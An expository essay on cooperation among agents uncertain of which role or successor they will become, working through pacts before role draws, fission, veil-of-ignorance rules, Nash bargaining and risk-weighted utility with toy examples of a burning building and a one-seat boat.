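# Cooperation between agents who do not know which future agent they will become

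## What it means not to know which agent you will become

An agent has identity uncertainty when it does not know which of several agents or positions it is or will become, whatever else it knows. People have it when they buy insurance, or when they write a constitution before anyone can tell whom its rules will favour. Philosophers study it through imaginary cases in which one person divides into two, and game theorists study related problems in programs that can read or copy one another. Agents who share this uncertainty can often agree to things they would refuse once each knew its own position. How much they can agree to, and whether they have any reason to keep the agreement afterwards, depends on what they do not know.

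Two stylised cases illustrate this. In the burning building, a fair draw will trap either Ann or Ben in a fire and leave the other outside, free to go in or not. A rescue gives the trapped agent 100 and the rescuer −10. If nobody goes in, both get 0. In the boat, there is one seat for two people, one of whom will turn out to be unable to swim, with even odds on which. The seat is worth 100 to that person and 20 to the swimmer, who faces only a long cold swim without it. Whoever goes without the seat gets 0. The role draw is the moment that settles who occupies which position, and a pact is an agreement made before the draw about what the agent in each role will do.

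### Expected utility, equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma

The numbers in both cases are utilities, which measure how much an agent wants an outcome. Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions*, sets out the standard way of using them. A woman going for a walk does not know whether it will rain. Rain and no rain are the possible states of the world, and each act open to her (umbrella, no umbrella) yields a definite consequence in each state. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences among acts meet certain conditions of rationality behaves as if she had a probability p for every state s and a utility U for every consequence, and chose the act A with the highest expected utility:

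EU(A) = Σ p(s) · U(A(s))

For Ann before the role draw, the states are "I am inside" and "I am outside", each with probability ½.

When two people each make a choice, the best act for one may depend on what the other does. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing only her own. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it, and the standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a version in which two partners in crime can each confess or stay silent. If both stay silent, each gets −1, and if both confess, each gets −5. If only one confesses, the confessor gets 0 and the other gets −8. Confessing is better whatever the partner does (0 beats −1, and −5 beats −8), so two rational players who care only about themselves both confess and do worse than if both had stayed silent.

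The burning building does not look like this at first. After the draw only one agent has anything to decide, and for that agent the choice is between −10 and 0. But suppose that Ann and Ben each choose a policy beforehand. Their expected utilities, Ann's first, are then:

| | Ben rescues if outside | Ben never rescues |
|---|---|---|
| Ann rescues if outside | 45, 45 | −5, 50 |
| Ann never rescues | 50, −5 | 0, 0 |

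When both agents are willing to rescue, each has an even chance of gaining 100 by being saved and an even chance of losing 10 by rescuing, so each expects 45. An agent who never rescues, paired with one who does, expects 50, because it can still be saved but never loses the 10. Its partner has only the even chance of losing 10, and so expects −5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and its only equilibrium is that neither agent rescues, which leaves both with 0. A pact that both were certain to keep would raise this to 45 each.

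### Ex ante, interim and ex post

Whether "nobody rescues anybody" is a bad outcome depends on when one evaluates it. Economists distinguish three stages: ex ante, before anyone knows their role; interim, when each person knows only their own private information; and ex post, when everything is known. An outcome is efficient, roughly, if no alternative would make someone better off and nobody worse off. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) compares six concepts of efficiency, which differ in the stage at which welfare is evaluated and in whether they include incentive constraints, the limits that arise because people may misreport what only they know.

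Suppose that, ex post, Ben is inside the building and Ann is outside. Leaving Ben there is horrible but efficient in this sense, since any rescue costs Ann 10. The same holds with the roles reversed. Ex ante, though, both agents prefer 45 to 0, so a policy of no rescue is inefficient. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) gives the general rule that ex ante efficiency implies ex post efficiency in every state, but the converse can fail. It can fail because the weights that an outcome implicitly gives to each person's welfare may change from state to state ex post, whereas an ex ante efficient rule must use the same weights throughout. For example, giving the boat's seat to the swimmer is the best choice only if the swimmer's welfare counts at least five times as much as the other person's, since 5 × 20 = 100. The weights must therefore favour Ann when she is the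 swimmer and Ben when he is, and no single set of weights can do both.

The building example hardly has an interim stage, because both agents can see who is inside. A variant of the boat example does. Separate coin flips decide whether Ann can swim and whether Ben can, and each learns only their own result. One rule gives the seat to whoever cannot swim, with a coin toss if they are alike. Another always tosses a coin. Ex ante, the need rule is worth 40 to each agent and the plain toss 30, so both prefer the need rule. At the interim stage, someone who cannot swim still prefers the need rule, which is worth 75 to them against 50 for the toss, but someone who can swim expects only 5 from the need rule and 10 from the toss. A swimmer also has a motive to lie under the need rule, because claiming to be unable to swim raises their expectation from 5 to 15 if the other agent is honest. Agreement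 is therefore easy before the flips but harder afterwards, because of self-interest and dishonesty.

Holmstrom and Myerson also found that people may unanimously reject a rule even when it is efficient given their incentives. They proved that some efficient rules are "durable", meaning that people would not unanimously reject them. Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, then studied the timing of commitment, asking how far contracts can secure efficient outcomes when some parties know things that others do not.

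### Four kinds of ignorance

So far, Ann has not known her role because it has not yet been drawn. Chance will give her one of two roles, and the expected-utility formula applies unchanged. Three other conditions are described in similar terms, but results about one do not automatically apply to the others.

In fission, or copying, one agent becomes two. If a machine divides Ann so that one successor wakes in the burning building and the other wakes outside, no draw takes place. She can know in advance everything that will happen.

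An agent with self-locating uncertainty knows what the world is like but not which agent in it she is now. In *Asymmetric personal identity*, Sider (2018) describes a person who has just divided into two successors. One lies in a red recovery room and the other in a blue one, and neither has opened her eyes. Each can sensibly wonder which room she is in, though both know all the facts about the hospital. If such copies have to act, they may also be choosing together, which raises further difficulties.

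Finally, an agent may not know what it will want. Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, imagine a club whose members design its constitution, typically a voting procedure, before their future preferences have formed. The unknown is U in the formula, so the members cannot use their current preferences to value an outcome. They have to decide what the club should do for each set of preferences they might come to have. A forum post, *Meta-agentic Prisoner’s Dilemmas*, applies this idea to two players who share beliefs and a decision procedure but not values. When both cooperate, each seems to act against their own values, but the choice makes sense from behind a shared veil of ignorance about values. A veil of ignorance is a standpoint, real or imagined, from which one chooses without knowing who one is. The boat example is milder than either of these, because learning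 that it cannot swim changes how much the agent values the seat but not its wish to stay alive.

### Does fission leave anything to be uncertain about?

If Ann knows that one successor will wake in the fire and the other outside, it is not obvious what she could still be unsure of. Derek Parfit, whose view Sider summarises, held that the original person ceases to exist when she divides, but that this need not trouble her, because each successor preserves what she cares about in survival without being identical with her. David Lewis wanted to keep identity tied to what matters in survival, so he proposed that there were two people all along, who shared a body until the division. On his account, "I will wake in the red room", said before the division, is neither true nor false, because "I" does not refer to either one in particular.

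Sider still finds room for uncertainty. He imagines someone who has gone through fission many times and remembers waking in a red room about half the time and in a blue one the other half. Putting himself in her place, he expects to wake in a recovery room and is 50 per cent confident that it will be red. This is hard to reconcile with his preferred theory of persons, on which she can truly say both that she will wake in the red room and that she will wake in the blue one. He responds by proposing a special kind of thought about one's own future, which he calls *de se futura*. It allows uncertainty about what one will experience even when one knows every fact about who will be where. He claims only that this uncertainty is permissible, so an agent who sees nothing uncertain in the situation makes no mistake either.

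Physicists and philosophers have debated the same question about Hugh Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each on its own branch of the world. In *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood*, David Wallace distinguishes two ways to view branching. A person can expect to *become one* of their successors without knowing which, or can accept that they will certainly have several descendants and act for their benefit, just as people in an unbranching world act for the benefit of a single future self. *The Quantum Measurement Problem* (2007) adds that if the causal and structural links to a future self are a reason to care about one successor, they are no weaker a reason when there is a second.

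In *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse*, Hilary Greaves argues that decision theory never needed uncertainty. An agent facing an ordinary gamble considers every possible successor because she does not know which will be real, whereas an agent facing fission considers them all because they will all be real. The weights in the second agent's calculation measure how she divides her concern among her successors. Simon Saunders argues in *What is Probability?* that someone who wants to provide for several successors needs weights because she has to divide limited resources among them, and any division implies a weighting. *Everettian theory as pure wave mechanics plus a no-collapse probability postulate* (2019) replies that Greaves gave up uncertainty too quickly, since the possibility that a successor will not know her branch until she looks is enough to ground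 decisions made beforehand.

For the burning building, Ann can leave this dispute open. Suppose that before she divides she can fix an instruction that the successor outside will carry out. Let w be the weight on the successor inside. The instruction "go in" is worth

100w − 10(1 − w) = 110w − 10

and doing nothing is worth 0. With w = ½ the instruction is worth 45, the same as the pact between Ann and Ben. It beats doing nothing whenever w is greater than 1/11. Nothing in that calculation depends on whether w is the probability of being the trapped one or the share of Ann's concern that goes to her. Nor does it matter if Ann refuses to divide her concern and gives each successor a full weight of 1. The totals double to 90 against 0, and the ranking stays put.

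The most awkward limit of the equivalence concerns death. *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'* (2009) deals with people who think they could be sure of waking up lucky by arranging to die on every unlucky branch. The total amount of a person, which the paper calls measure, can shrink, even though probabilities always add up to one. Suppose the trapped successor dies without rescue, and Ann asks only how things will go for whoever is left to experience them. Without a rescue, the one survivor is unharmed. With a rescue, there are two survivors, one of them worse off by 10. If Ann averages over survivors, she forbids the rescue. If she instead gives each successor a share of her concern, she counts the death as a loss and orders the rescue.

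Price objects more generally that two decisions can involve the same calculation without giving the agent the same reasons. In his example, a shark takes his right leg, and a clinic offers to grow a copy of the left one. The operation carries a small risk of leaving him with no legs, and accepting seems sensible. Then he learns that the surgeons will copy all of him and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up legless in another ward. He is still uncomfortable when he hears that the other ward is on a branch with very low weight. In an ordinary gamble, he could discount the unlucky version of himself because that person would almost certainly never exist, but after branching that person does exist, and his loss is no less real because the branch has a low weight.

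Price concludes that an agent about to divide is choosing for a group, and that a weighted sum is only one way to do so. One alternative he offers is a floor below which no descendant may fall, at least not for modest gains to others. In the building the two approaches probably agree, because a gain of 100 is not modest beside a loss of 10. They disagree if Ann divides into twelve, eleven of whom gain 10 while one loses 100. The equally weighted sum is just above zero, but the floor rules this option out. Price's conclusion seems right to me as far as it goes. Comparing 45 with 0 settles what a self-interested agent should prefer before an ordinary draw, but before a fission it does so only for an agent who already wants to weigh successors' outcomes that way.

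### "Eternalized Expected Utility"

All of these cases assume a clear boundary between one agent and another. *An analysis of decision-making under uncertainty about personal identity*, an essay posted to the forum LessWrong, questions that assumption. It argues that even a pure egoist must give weight to everyone's welfare, a view it calls "Eternalized Expected Utility". The essay has little standing, because the forum's automatic filter rejected it under a rule against text written with heavy help from language models, and its author labels it speculative. The claim is still worth testing, because if it were true, the agent outside the burning building would have a selfish reason to go in and would not need a pact.

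The argument starts from reductionism, the view that being the same person consists only of physical and psychological relations. The author then narrows the available positions to two. Closed individualism holds that each subject is separate and bounded, while open individualism holds that a single subject is, in some sense, present in every conscious being. According to the author, experience cannot settle which is true, because nobody ever experiences their own absence, and oblivion, reincarnation and becoming everyone else all look the same beforehand. A rational agent must therefore give open individualism more than negligible credence. Since other people's future pain might be one's own, an egoist's calculation must include a term for "self as others". The author denies that this leads to total altruism. Ordinary self-interest remains rational, but extreme exploitation and shifting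 suffering onto others become irrational.

The first problem is how large the egoist's credence in open individualism must be. Call it q, and suppose the egoist is outside the building after the draw. If open individualism is true, a rescue is worth 100 − 10 = 90 to the one subject there is. If it is false, the rescue is worth −10 to the egoist. The expected value is 90q − 10(1 − q), or 100q − 10, which is positive only if q is above 10 per cent. For the swimmer in the boat, who would give up 20 so that the other gains 100, the threshold is 20 per cent. A credence that is merely "not zero" may fall below both thresholds, and "not negligible" is too vague to establish that it meets either.

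The appeal to experience does not supply a probability either. If two hypotheses predict the same experiences, experience cannot tell us which is true, but one may still have been more plausible to begin with. The author adds that nobody can be certain of a proposition that no one will ever be in a position to know. But we can be very confident of one such proposition, that the universe will some day contain no observers.

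Large numbers create the opposite problem. If q is one in ten thousand, a benefit of 1 to each of a million strangers is worth 100 to the egoist, enough to justify a sacrifice of just under 100. The same reasoning requires no sacrifice in the burning building but something close to full altruism when there are enough beneficiaries. The moderate position described in the paper comes from separate remarks about how agency and coordination depend on people looking after themselves, and does not follow from the formula.

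A deeper objection comes from Price, who argues that personal identity doesn't matter to decision theory. The calculation uses what the agent cares about at the time of choosing. He imagines choosing for the good of a group of children and then learning that he will be reincarnated as one of them. He could respond by caring only about the child he will be, weighting each candidate by his credence that he will be that child, but rationality doesn't require this. The objection applies equally to the LessWrong essay. An egoist who cares about the person who will remember her life and carry out her plans already knows that a stranger is not that person. If she learned that she and the stranger were one subject in some deep sense, she would know a new metaphysical fact, but her preferences could stay the same.

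Parfit's view, which the author claims to be extending, doesn't help here either. On Greaves's account of that view, the relation that matters for survival comes in degrees, and its degree is zero between the stages of entirely separate people. Sider's case of Walter Mitty supports the same point. His Mitty leads a dull suburban life by day and fights crime by night. The nighttime Mitty remembers the days, but the daytime Mitty never remembers the nights. Sider judges that the daytime Mitty has no self-interested reason to care what happens to the nighttime one, even though they share a body. If he is right, merely sharing in consciousness is unlikely to ground selfish concern. This argument rests on a judgement about an odd case, and a convinced open individualist could reject it.

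The argument does apply to one sort of egoist, who wants her future experiences to go well *whoever she turns out to be*, whether or not that person shares her memories or character. If her credence in open individualism is above 10 per cent, she will go into the fire without being asked. More familiar egoists, who care about their own continuing lives, will still need a reason to go in after the draw has left them outside.

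## What agents agree to before roles are drawn

A selfish agent who would never enter a burning building to save a stranger may still be glad to promise a rescue, as long as she does not yet know who will need it. Before a fair draw, a pact of mutual rescue is worth 45 each to Ann and Ben. After the draw, the agent outside the building would lose 10 by honouring the pact and will be tempted not to go in. That problem is separate from whether the two would sign, so we assume for now that both will keep their promises.

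### When both agents sign

The draw does not have to be fair. Let q be Ann's chance of being the one trapped, and suppose both agents know it. To Ann the pact is worth

100q − 10(1 − q) = 110q − 10

and to Ben, whose chance of being trapped is 1 − q, it is worth

100(1 − q) − 10q = 100 − 110q

Ann gains by signing if q is above 1/11, and Ben gains if q is below 10/11. Both sign when q is between those values, roughly 9 to 91 per cent. Their expected gains from signing always add up to 90, so a change in q only moves value from one agent to the other. At q = 1/5, Ann expects 12 and Ben 78, and she still signs. At q = 1/20, she expects −4.5 and refuses, so both get 0.

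The range is this wide because a rescue does so much good for so little. If a rescue gives the trapped agent b and costs the rescuer c, both agents sign when

c/(b + c) < q < b/(b + c)

With a benefit of 100 and a cost of 50, q would have to lie between 1/3 and 2/3. When the cost equals the benefit, the range closes. The agents therefore don't need to be completely ignorant of their roles, but they need to be more uncertain about them when the cost of helping is high.

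They also need to have similar beliefs. If Ann and Ben are each 95 per cent sure that the other will be the one trapped, both expect −4.5 from the pact and neither signs, even if the draw is in fact fair. (A case in which only one of them knows q is harder still.)

Payments would change this. At q = 1/20, Ben could offer Ann something worth between 4.5 and 94.5 to her in return for signing. If the agents could also pay each other after the draw, they would hardly need a pact, because the trapped agent would willingly give up more than 10 for a rescue worth 100. Pacts matter most when the agent who needs help can offer only a promise at the time.

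### How early information destroys a pact

Now suppose that the draw is fair, but someone publishes a forecast of who will be trapped before Ann and Ben can sign. If the forecast is right 80 per cent of the time, the agent forecast to be safe still has a 20 per cent chance of being trapped, so that agent expects 12 from the pact and signs. The other agent expects 78. Since neither knew in advance which of them the forecast would favour, each could expect the average of 12 and 78, which is 45, the same as without a forecast.

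A forecast that is right 95 per cent of the time ends the pact, because the agent forecast to be safe now expects to lose by signing. Greater accuracy only redistributes the expected gains until it reaches 10/11, beyond which they disappear all at once. Before hearing such a forecast, each agent would give up anything less than 45 to prevent its publication.

Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, modelled an economy in which people own corn now and claims to corn next year, when the harvest depends on which of two states occurs. In his example everyone has 100 units now and will have 200 next year in the good state, which has a probability of 0.6, or 80 in the bad one. Someone who alone learned the coming state could sell the claims she knew to be worthless, and her expected utility would rise from 9.54 to 10.21.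 If everyone learned it at the same time, prices would adjust, people would consume what they would have consumed anyway, and expected utility would stay at 9.54, so the information would have no value to the community as a whole.

Advance information can make people worse off in expectation when they start from different positions. In a simpler case than Hirshleifer's, one farmer grows 100 units of corn in a wet year and none in a dry year, and another does the reverse. The two kinds of year are equally likely, and each farmer's utility from x units is √x. If each keeps their own harvest, both have an expected utility of 5. If they agree to split whatever grows, each is sure of 50 units and a utility of about 7.1. But if a reliable weather announcement comes before they have agreed, the farmer whose crop will grow has no reason to share. In Hirshleifer's terms, the announcement adds a "distributive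 risk" to the risk from the weather. He concluded that a community of risk-averse people would pay someone who knew the outcome not to reveal it before they traded.

However, if people have already traded to the positions they want, an announcement no longer gives them this reason to object. Likewise, a forecast does no harm to Ann and Ben if it arrives after they have signed and they keep their word. People can also often use information to produce more. In a second version of Hirshleifer's model, everyone can give up one unit of corn now to grow either 25 extra units in the good state or 24 in the bad one. A public announcement then lets everyone plant for the right state, and this gain must be weighed against the distributive risk.

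*The Two Faces of Information*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, makes a similar comparison within a single model. In the model, public information helps people who protect themselves against shocks and hinders those who share risks through markets, and the paper works out when the second effect is larger. In the burning building example, a perfect forecast could be better than the pact if it let the agent in danger stay at home. Each agent would then have an even chance of avoiding a loss of 100, which is worth 50, and nobody would lose 10 carrying out a rescue.

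### Buchanan, Tullock and unanimous rules

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock applied the same idea to whole societies in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They separated the choice of a constitution from the everyday political choices that people later make under it. People who choose a constitution cannot predict how its rules will affect their own welfare, so even selfish people don't know which rules to want. The Monkey Cage's *James Buchanan was committed to basic democratic values* (2017) quotes Buchanan's explanation that such a person has no reason to favour the interests of a section or class, because he is "unable to predict the role that he will be playing". He will instead favour rules that are generally advantageous.

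For example, suppose a rule would allow any 51 people in a community of 100 to take 10 units from each of the other 49, with a quarter of what they take lost in the transfer. Each member of the majority would gain about 7.2 units. If everyone has a 51 per cent chance of being in the majority, each person expects to lose about 1.2 units, so they will all reject the rule. But someone who already knows she will be in the majority will want it.

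This is why Buchanan and Tullock could ask for unanimity without expecting deadlock. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of the same book, they argue that if reaching decisions took no time or bargaining, a rational individual would always want political decisions to require everyone's consent, because she could veto any decision that would harm her. But decisions take both, and a single holdout can block them. People might therefore agree unanimously on a constitution that lets later decisions pass with less than unanimous support. The Monkey Cage stresses that Buchanan wanted unanimity only for choosing the rules.

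The argument weakens as agents become more certain of their future roles. In the example above, anyone more than about 58 per cent sure of being in the majority expects to gain from the rule that lets the majority take from the minority, and people who write real constitutions often know their own wealth, region and religion. A veto also protects existing arrangements, even unjust ones, because anyone confident of continuing to benefit from them can refuse every alternative.

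Uncertainty about position also doesn't determine which of several beneficial rules people will choose. The people in the burning building had only one possible pact, but those in the boat have many, one for each way of weighting a lottery for the seat.

### Three ways to allocate the seat

Let p be the chance that the seat goes to the person who cannot swim. That person's expected payoff is then 100p, and the swimmer's is 20(1 − p). Three well-known ways of choosing p give three different values.

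The first is to maximise expected utility from behind a veil of ignorance, as the economist John Harsanyi proposed in the 1950s. Ann has an even chance of being in either role, so a policy is worth

½ · 100p + ½ · 20(1 − p) = 10 + 40p

to her, and the same to Ben. This is highest at p = 1. The non-swimmer always gets the seat, and each agent expects 50 before the draw.

If the two don't start talking until they know their roles, they have to bargain. The disagreement point is what each party gets if no agreement is reached. Suppose that the boat leaves without either of them in that case, so both get 0. The Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. Here the product is

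100p · 20(1 − p) = 2,000p(1 − p)

which is highest at p = ½. They toss a coin, and the non-swimmer expects 50 while the swimmer expects 10.

Finally, they might make the role that does worse do as well as possible. This follows the spirit of the philosopher John Rawls, who held that people behind the veil would choose the arrangement with the best minimum. The non-swimmer's expectation rises with p and the swimmer's falls, so the lower of the two is as high as it can be when they are equal:

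100p = 20(1 − p), so p = 1/6

Each role now expects about 16.7, and the person who cannot swim gets the seat only one time in six.

| Rule | Chance that the non-swimmer gets the seat | Non-swimmer expects | Swimmer expects | Worth to each agent before the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility behind the veil | 1 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Nash solution between known roles | 1/2 | 50 | 10 | 30 |
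| Equal expected utilities | 1/6 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

Harsanyi and Nash disagree in this table only because their rules are applied at different times. If Ann and Ben use the Nash solution before the draw, each expects 10 + 40p, so the product of their gains is (10 + 40p)², which is highest at p = 1. Equalising also gives p = 1 if it is applied to Ann and Ben rather than to the swimmer and the non-swimmer, because their expectations before the draw are equal whatever p is, and p = 1 makes both as high as possible. So the rules all recommend giving the seat to the non-swimmer if each agent first averages over the roles they might draw, and they diverge only when each role is represented separately in the bargaining.

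Early information therefore also does harm in the boat case, though less than in the building case. If Ann and Ben learn their roles before they bargain, they can still reach an agreement, but its value, measured before the draw, falls from 50 to 30.

### Whose utilities are comparable?

The value p = 1 depends on the claim that the seat is worth five times as much to the non-swimmer as to the swimmer. If Ann and Ben face a real draw, this claim is fairly easy to understand. Ann can ask herself whether she would rather be sure of a seat if she turns out to be unable to swim or if she turns out to be a swimmer. She is comparing two of her own possible futures, and her answers to questions like this put both roles on a single scale.

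The problem is harder if the veil is imaginary and the people behind it already have different preferences. *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (Garrabrant, 2022) explains why. A person's preferences among gambles determine a utility function only up to an arbitrary zero point and unit, so multiplying all of someone's utilities by ten gives numbers that describe the same preferences. But if we do this to the swimmer's utilities, so that the seat is worth 200 instead of 20, the expected-utility rule gives the swimmer the seat every time, and the equalising rule now sets p at 2/3. The Nash solution stays at ½, because multiplying one person's gains by a constant multiplies every product of gains by that constant, so the same agreement still has the largest product.

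Garrabrant illustrates the danger with two kinds of "utility monster". Cookie Monster gets so much utility from every cookie that a utilitarian would give him nearly everything. Oscar the Grouch dislikes everything so much that even the best world barely raises his utility above zero, so an egalitarian who tries to raise the lowest utility would spend nearly everything on him. In the boat example, the equalising rule treats the swimmer rather like Oscar, giving the swimmer most of the chances because the swimmer's utility can't rise above 20.

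The zero point matters as well, but only to some of the rules. The boat's numbers put a non-swimmer without a seat and a swimmer without a seat both at 0, although one may drown and the other gets cold. Suppose that a cold swim is really worth 80 on the non-swimmer's scale, and that a seat is worth 100 to either of them. The seat still adds 100 for one and 20 for the other, so Harsanyi's rule still gives p = 1 and the Nash solution still gives ½. Equalising now requires

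100p = 80 + 20(1 − p), so p = 5/6

The non-swimmer's chance of getting the seat under the equalising rule has risen from 1/6 to 5/6, only because the numbers now include how badly off each person was at the start. I think 5/6 is much closer to what Rawls had in mind, since the worst-off person in this story is surely the one who may drown.

### The geometric expectation

Garrabrant proposes a way to avoid choosing between utilitarianism and egalitarianism. He separates three things an agent behind the veil might need to know: the probability of being each person, the zero point of each person's utility, and the unit for measuring it. The utilitarian needs the probabilities and the units, while the egalitarian needs the zero points and the units. He has some hope of finding the probabilities and the zero points, but no independent way to fix the units, so he suggests choosing whichever units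 make the two theories agree.

To find them, he maximises the expected logarithm of expected utility. The inner expectation covers uncertainty about the world and any lottery the agents use, and the outer one covers uncertainty about who one is. This is the same as maximising a geometric expectation, in which one raises each person's expected utility to the power of the probability of being that person and multiplies the results. For the boat, with even odds, the geometric expectation is

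√(100p · 20(1 − p))

and its maximum is at p = ½, the Nash solution. The non-swimmer then expects 50 and the swimmer 10. Now change the units so that each of these counts as 1, by dividing the non-swimmer's utilities by 50 and the swimmer's by 10. Their expectations become 2p and 2(1 − p). An egalitarian makes them equal, which gives p = ½. A utilitarian finds that the average is 1 whatever p is, and so has no objection to ½.

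The general proof is similar. It starts with the action that has the highest expected logarithm of utility and sets the units so that everyone gets exactly 1 from it. If some other action gave a higher average, 1 + ε, then mixing in a tiny chance of that action would raise the average utility at a rate of ε. The logarithm has a slope of 1 at 1, so the average logarithm would rise at the same rate, and the original action could not have been the best. The original action is therefore a utilitarian optimum in these units. It is also an egalitarian optimum, because raising anyone above 1 without pushing someone else below 1 would raise the average, which the proof has just ruled out.

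Caspar Oesterheld pointed out in a comment on the post that this shows that the Nash solution satisfies both theories, but not that it is the only outcome that does. Garrabrant agreed that his original claim might be wrong and corrected it. His counterexample has three people. The first can get at most 1, and the other two can get any amounts b and c with b² + c² ≤ 1. Measuring the first person's utility in large enough units makes it so small a number that this person is the worst off under almost any division between the other two. An egalitarian who looks only at the minimum then gives the first person the full 1 and doesn't care which of those divisions the other two adopt. Many divisions can then satisfy both theories. The solution is unique if everyone must end up with the same utility, and the problem cannot arise with only two people, so the boat example is unaffected.

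Garrabrant had started by describing a utilitarian as someone who wants to satisfy everyone's goals. Anthony DiGiovanni objected that most utilitarians want to promote welfare instead. He said that someone kicking a puppy without his knowledge would thwart his goals but not make him worse off. He also doubted that many utilitarians would feel obliged to make paperclips just because 99.99 per cent of agents wanted them. Oesterheld answered that economists who study social choice usually do mean preferences, partly because preferences provide a sound basis for numerical utilities and nothing comparable exists for pleasure. Garrabrant accepted that he should have specified preference utilitarianism.

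I think DiGiovanni's follow-up is the more important point. He compared a world where the paperclip-makers have as much bargaining power as anyone else with one where they are all confined to a box. If they have no feelings, one may have reason to make paperclips for them in the first world but not in the second. The Nash solution is about what people with the power to refuse can agree on, and it depends on what happens if they refuse. If the swimmer would take the seat when talks failed, the disagreement point would be 20 for the swimmer and 0 for the non-swimmer, and no lottery could improve on it for both. Someone who cared about both people's welfare would still want the non-swimmer to have the seat.

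Because the Nash solution does not depend on the units of utility, it also does not depend on how much is at stake. If the probability of being the non-swimmer is w instead of ½, the geometric expectation is highest at p = w, whether the seat is worth 100 to the non-swimmer or a million. Garrabrant recommends Nash bargaining as a default for people who have no principled way to compare utilities, and adds that they might want it for fairness even if they had one. In a real role draw, Ann can compare utilities, so if she uses the Nash solution between roles, she gives up 20 in expected utility for fairness between two people she might become.

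### Attitudes to risk

Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, traces the dispute between Harsanyi and Rawls to three assumptions about the veil and to their conflicting views about which final principle is more attractive. Harsanyi thought that people could compare everyone's utilities, would give themselves an equal chance of being each person, and would maximise expected utility, which leads to average utilitarianism. Rawls thought that they could only rank outcomes, at least well enough to identify the worst-off group, and could not assign probabilities to being anyone. He concluded that they would use maximin, choosing the option with the best worst case. His two further conditions for using maximin were that people care little about gains beyond the minimum they can guarantee, and that the alternatives could turn out much worse than that minimum.

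These conditions don't fit the boat example well. Ann knows the odds of the draw, and with the original numbers no lottery guarantees her more than the 0 she gets without the seat, because one of the two always goes without it. If she looks only at the worst final outcome, she has no reason to prefer one value of p to another.

Buchak looks for a position between the two. Her theory of risk-weighted expected utility adds a "risk function" r to utilities and probabilities, where r(p) is the weight a person gives to a benefit she has probability p of getting. A person who maximises ordinary expected utility has r(p) = p. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², so that a benefit with an 80 per cent chance gets a weight of 0.64 and one with a 30 per cent chance gets 0.09.

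Her main example is someone deciding whether to leave a dull job worth 4 for a start-up. The start-up has a 20 per cent chance of turning out to be worth 1, a 50 per cent chance of 4, a 29 per cent chance of 6, and a 1 per cent chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, so Harsanyi's agent would just about take the risk. Buchak builds up the risk-weighted value in steps. The person is sure of at least 1, has an 80 per cent chance of at least 3 more, a 30 per cent chance of 2 more than that, and a 1 per cent chance of a final 1. With r(p) = p² the start-up is worth

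1 + 0.64 · 3 + 0.09 · 2 + 0.0001 · 1 = 3.1001

and the cautious person keeps the dull job. The same numbers can describe a society in which 20 per cent of people live at level 1, 50 per cent at level 4, and so on. If people behind the veil are cautious in this way, they will give more weight to the interests of those who are worse off than others, though not all the weight. Buchak calls this view "relative prioritarianism".

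Buchak thinks that many attitudes to risk are rational, so she needs a reason why everyone behind the veil should share a cautious one. She asks us to imagine an acquaintance with a painful shoulder, who is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle much worse, while ice would help a pulled muscle a little and do nothing for a spasm. You might reasonably choose heat for yourself, but Buchak thinks you should choose ice for your acquaintance if you don't know how they feel about risk. In general, she thinks that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. People choosing social rules behind the veil are also choosing for others whose attitudes to risk they don't know.

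This is a good argument about justice, but it is less relevant to pacts. Ann is choosing for herself before the draw, and she knows how she feels about risk. Under Buchak's principle, others should defer to a person's attitude to risk when they know it, so the principle gives Ann no reason to be more cautious than she is.

Nor would caution lead her to choose a lower p in the boat. Buchak considers only cases in which each social position has a certain outcome, whereas a seat lottery adds a second risk to the risk of being in one role or the other. If one treats the whole thing as a single gamble, Ann has an even chance of getting the seat whatever p is. Raising p only makes it more likely that she gets it when it is worth 100 to her instead of 20. Her risk-weighted utility is

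20 · r(½) + 80 · r(p/2)

which increases with p for anyone who prefers a better chance of the best outcome to a worse one. However cautious Ann is, she should choose p = 1.

The answer can change only if the agent treats each role's *expected* utility as the outcome of being in that role. The better-off role's advantage then gets a weight of r(½), and the best p is 1 if r(½) is above 1/6 and 1/6 if it is below. If r squares probabilities, the weight is ¼, so even this fairly cautious agent gives the seat to the non-swimmer. A sufficiently cautious agent would equalise the two roles' expected utilities. The value 1/6 therefore comes from a concern with how the roles fare on average, which is closer to a concern about fairness than to an ordinary dislike of risk.

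In the burning building case, caution can change the decision, but whether it favors the pact again depends on the zero point. If the utilities are taken literally, the pact replaces a certain 0 with a gamble between 100 and −10, and an agent who used maximin would refuse it. But the trapped agent's 0 is presumably death, and the outsider's 0 is an ordinary day. If an ordinary day is worth 100 and death 0, Ann has an even chance of each without the pact and gets either 100 or 90 with it. The pact still raises her expected utility by 45, from 50 to 95, but for the agent with r(p) = p² it raises the value from 25 to 92.5. This larger gain fits how most cautious people would see the pact, as insurance.

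The philosopher Orri Stefánsson argues, in reply to Buchak, that her cautious agents are not cautious enough. Many people dislike ambiguity. They would rather bet on a coin they know is fair than on one that is either double-headed or double-tailed, even though they think heads is equally likely with both. He argues that this is a reasonable form of risk aversion. If so, Buchak's own principle requires people behind the veil to have it, but her theory cannot represent it. His alternative gives value to chances themselves, so how much a person's welfare contributes to the value of a society may depend on how well off everyone else is. The result is a kind of egalitarianism that, unlike Buchak's, can treat inequality as bad in itself.

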